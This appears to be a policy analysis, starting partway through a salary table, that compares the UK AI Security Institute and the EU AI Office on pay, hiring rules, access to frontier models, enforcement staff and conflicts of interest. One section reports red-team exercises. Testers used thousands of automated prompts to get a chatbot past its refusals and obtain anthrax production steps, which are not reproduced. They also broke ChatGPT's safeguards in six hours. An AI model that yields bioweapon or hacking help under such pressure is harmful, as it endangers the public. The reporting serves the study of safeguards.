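| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance sets these jobs apart. The institute's research posts are outside the government's ordinary pay framework for digital and data specialists because they need deep knowledge of frontier AI. At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, which adds about £21,600 a year at that level.

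Maximum pay has been £145,000 since at least April 2025, when an advert on the job site Jobijoba listed that figure. The base salary at the top has since risen by £5,835, and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Someone at that level now gets about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions but no more pay, while prices and the labs' offers have both risen.

Britain's special pay of £145,000 (about $195,000) only brings its testers almost level with the cap on most American federal salaries, which officials can earn without an exemption. It is about 15% of Anthropic's average cost per employee. Paying 100 technical staff at Anthropic's average would cost nearly $130 million a year, one and a half times the institute's whole budget.

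### Hiring without open competition

The British civil service normally has to hire through fair and open competition, which takes time. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that sought-after AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. A 2010 law lets the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, make exceptions to the competition requirement when the needs of the service justify them.

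In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help, and the two tried out "class approvals". Under these, the Commission agrees in advance to a small number of hires for a certain kind of role, on condition that candidates pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then choose people without asking about each one, but must report whom it hired. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

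The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the most senior or best-paid people hired this way. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 at the institute over about six months. Pay Band 2 is usually for directors who run a large part of a department, but at the institute it included software and research engineers as well as the heads of testing and alignment.

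All 15 approvals were for temporary appointments of 24 months, so the earliest will end around April 2027. Some appointees may get extensions or permanent posts. The institute will lose the senior staff who don't, even if no lab makes them an offer, and a lab that wants to hire them will know roughly when they are free.

### Arrivals from the labs, and departures

Several of the institute's leaders came from frontier labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and has advised the prime minister on AI. She became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Between them, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Many of their colleagues turned down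 multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to the New York Times, and some call the job a "tour of duty".

The institute does not appear to publish turnover figures, so the evidence on departures is limited to a few individual cases. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved up to a senior AI post in the institute's parent department in 2025 (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). His successor, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser who had helped set up the institute, replaced him (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy, left in October to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit.

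None of the three managers went to a lab, but that is weak evidence that the institute can compete for staff, because the labs mostly recruit researchers and engineers, whose moves seldom make the news. The institute's growth is better evidence. It went from dozens of staff to hundreds during the years when the labs were hiring hardest, though nobody outside knows how many of its preferred candidates turned it down.

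### Breaking into a chatbot

In May 2026 four of the institute's experts tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax, while a New York Times reporter watched. They first asked for the ingredients in various ways, and the chatbot refused. Then they ran their own algorithm, which sent it thousands of automated prompts. Eventually the chatbot gave them a list of materials and equipment, with step-by-step instructions. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

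The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. Because the testers are specialists with custom software, the six-hour figure is a better guide to what a well-organised criminal group might manage than to what an ordinary user could do.

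The labs act on the results. Xander Davies, who helps lead the team, says companies try to fix the problem, report back, and work with the institute to strengthen their systems. This is the testers' own account, and it doesn't show how long the next attack took. But the labs also include the institute's findings in their own safety documents, and they would have little reason to invent them.

Other tests measure what a model can do. One is a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. A lab can't just remove this skill, because it also helps people defend networks. The result is mainly useful for helping the government decide which attacks to prepare for.

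### Seventeen days without new models

The institute depends on the labs to let it test models before release. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and kept it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside America to get access, and it published its findings six days later. By September this access looked less secure. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 early that month without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

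The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Politico quoted an American official as saying that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model, but the institute's early access to Mythos suggests that officials had not always enforced it. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

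Seventeen days is a long time for this kind of work, since the institute's Mythos findings took six days. The interruption came from Washington, so British pay or recruitment rules could not have helped. Even a British law on access would put an American company in a difficult position if its own government had told it to wait.

The institute's access to the labs is also less deep than its own description suggests. It calls its view of their development methods "privileged", but the New York Times says its researchers aren't told how the top models are trained and created. Both can be true if the labs explain their general approach but withhold the details. Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on have to guess where it might have dangerous knowledge.

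In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal right to access models among ten gaps in Britain's rules. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about safety. The institute is not asking for such powers, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) rules out seeking to impose requirements on developers. That fits its role as a research body, but it also needs the labs' permission to do its job, which gives it a reason not to threaten them.

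The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went a little further on 30 November, when he proposed that independent experts check whether developers are managing risks properly, perhaps from inside the labs (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He had just received a letter from the institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He called his proposals the start of a conversation, and they give the institute no new powers for now.

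### What the European office can demand

The European Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026)). Under the EU's AI Act, the office supervises companies that provide general-purpose models. All must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document how the model works. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

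The office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

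Before August the office also depended on labs to grant access voluntarily. When members of the European Parliament asked about Mythos in the spring, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, could say only that access would become mandatory later in the year. Anthropic had meanwhile offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The British institute is strongest at testing models before release. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office no general right to test every model at that stage, because the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. A lab could also keep a model out of Europe or use it only for its own research.

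### About 35 people on enforcement

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI puts the number of enforcement staff at about 35. The two groups probably overlap. The Commission is adding staff, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports. A report by the think tank Pour Demain calls for many more, with at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

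The Commission's staff rules make it hard for the AI Office to recruit researchers. Pay follows a common scale based on grade and length of service, and the office has nothing like the British technical allowance. People who move from another country usually get an extra 16%, and staff pay a fairly low EU tax in place of national income tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the gap in salaries. Staff must normally be EU citizens, whereas the British institute may hire people of any nationality. Davies, who is American, could not ordinarily take a similar staff job in Brussels, and nor could most British researchers.

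Contractors can fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on biological risks and cyberattacks. The AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Some of those experts may come from a scientific panel that can formally warn the office about a dangerous model. The panel has 60 members, who serve for two years from June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. They must be independent of AI providers, and most have other jobs. If each gave ten days a year, their work would equal that of fewer than three full-time staff, so the panel is better suited to judging a difficult case than to routine testing.

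### People, powers and goodwill

Testing 20 major models a year and investigating incidents would take 62 specialists, on the assumptions used for the American testing centre. That is nearly twice as many people as the AI Office has working on enforcement. The British institute has enough technical staff for the testing, but many of them do other research.

The office doesn't have to test every model itself, because the Act makes companies do much of the testing and hand over the results. Its 35 people could also concentrate on the most dangerous models, as Touzet recommends. The office could then assign seven people to each of five frontier labs. If it divided its staff equally among 30 companies, it would have about one person per company, who would also have to deal with copyright and documentation.

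A fine discourages a lab from refusing a request, but officials still have to know what to request. Suppose a company says its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon and sends 200 pages of test results. An official who has never run such a test may not notice that the testers gave up after an hour or left the safeguards switched on, in which case the office would learn very little even though the company had obeyed the law.

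The British institute is more likely than the AI Office to notice when a company's test is weak, but it can only ask the company to do better. Britain could give the institute a legal right of access to models without losing its staff. The AI Office would find it harder to match the institute's expertise, because it would need different pay and nationality rules, and then several years of recruitment.

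### Knowledge and divided loyalty

Someone who has helped train a frontier model knows which tests it is likely to pass even if it isn't safe. Written rules can't supply this knowledge, and the labs don't volunteer it. This is the best reason to recruit from the labs, and it is strongest for the AI Office, which can request internal documents that only an insider would know how to read.

Such people may favour a former or future employer. Governments can deal with the first problem fairly well. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake after he joined, so nobody can reasonably suspect him of protecting those shares. Anthropic's value rose more than 200-fold between the beginning of 2023 and May 2026. Hogarth told the New York Times that the decision to sell was "expensive", and few people can afford to give up that much.

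A future job is harder to deal with, because an official can't sell it. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he was chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and planned to keep both jobs. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford soon left ARIA (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026). He did not work for the institute, but the case suggests that ministers were slow to see the problem.

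The institute's two-year appointments add to the concern that staff will be lenient towards the labs, since many will soon be looking for work and the labs are the obvious employers. This may do little harm among the testers who attack models, because finding a serious flaw makes them more employable to a lab, and the institute has found flaws in every leading model. Leniency is more likely in decisions that leave room for judgement, such as how strongly to word a warning or whether to publish it. Outsiders would struggle to notice because the institute keeps much of its research private.

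A compulsory wait before joining a lab would reduce the temptation. British civil servants may already need approval to take a new job for up to two years after they leave. But a one-year ban would be half as long as the typical appointment, and many good researchers would refuse the job because of it. A narrower rule that barred staff from discussing a job with any company whose model they were testing would do less damage to recruitment. The Civil Service Commission could also publish where the institute's senior staff go next, alongside the list of those who arrive.
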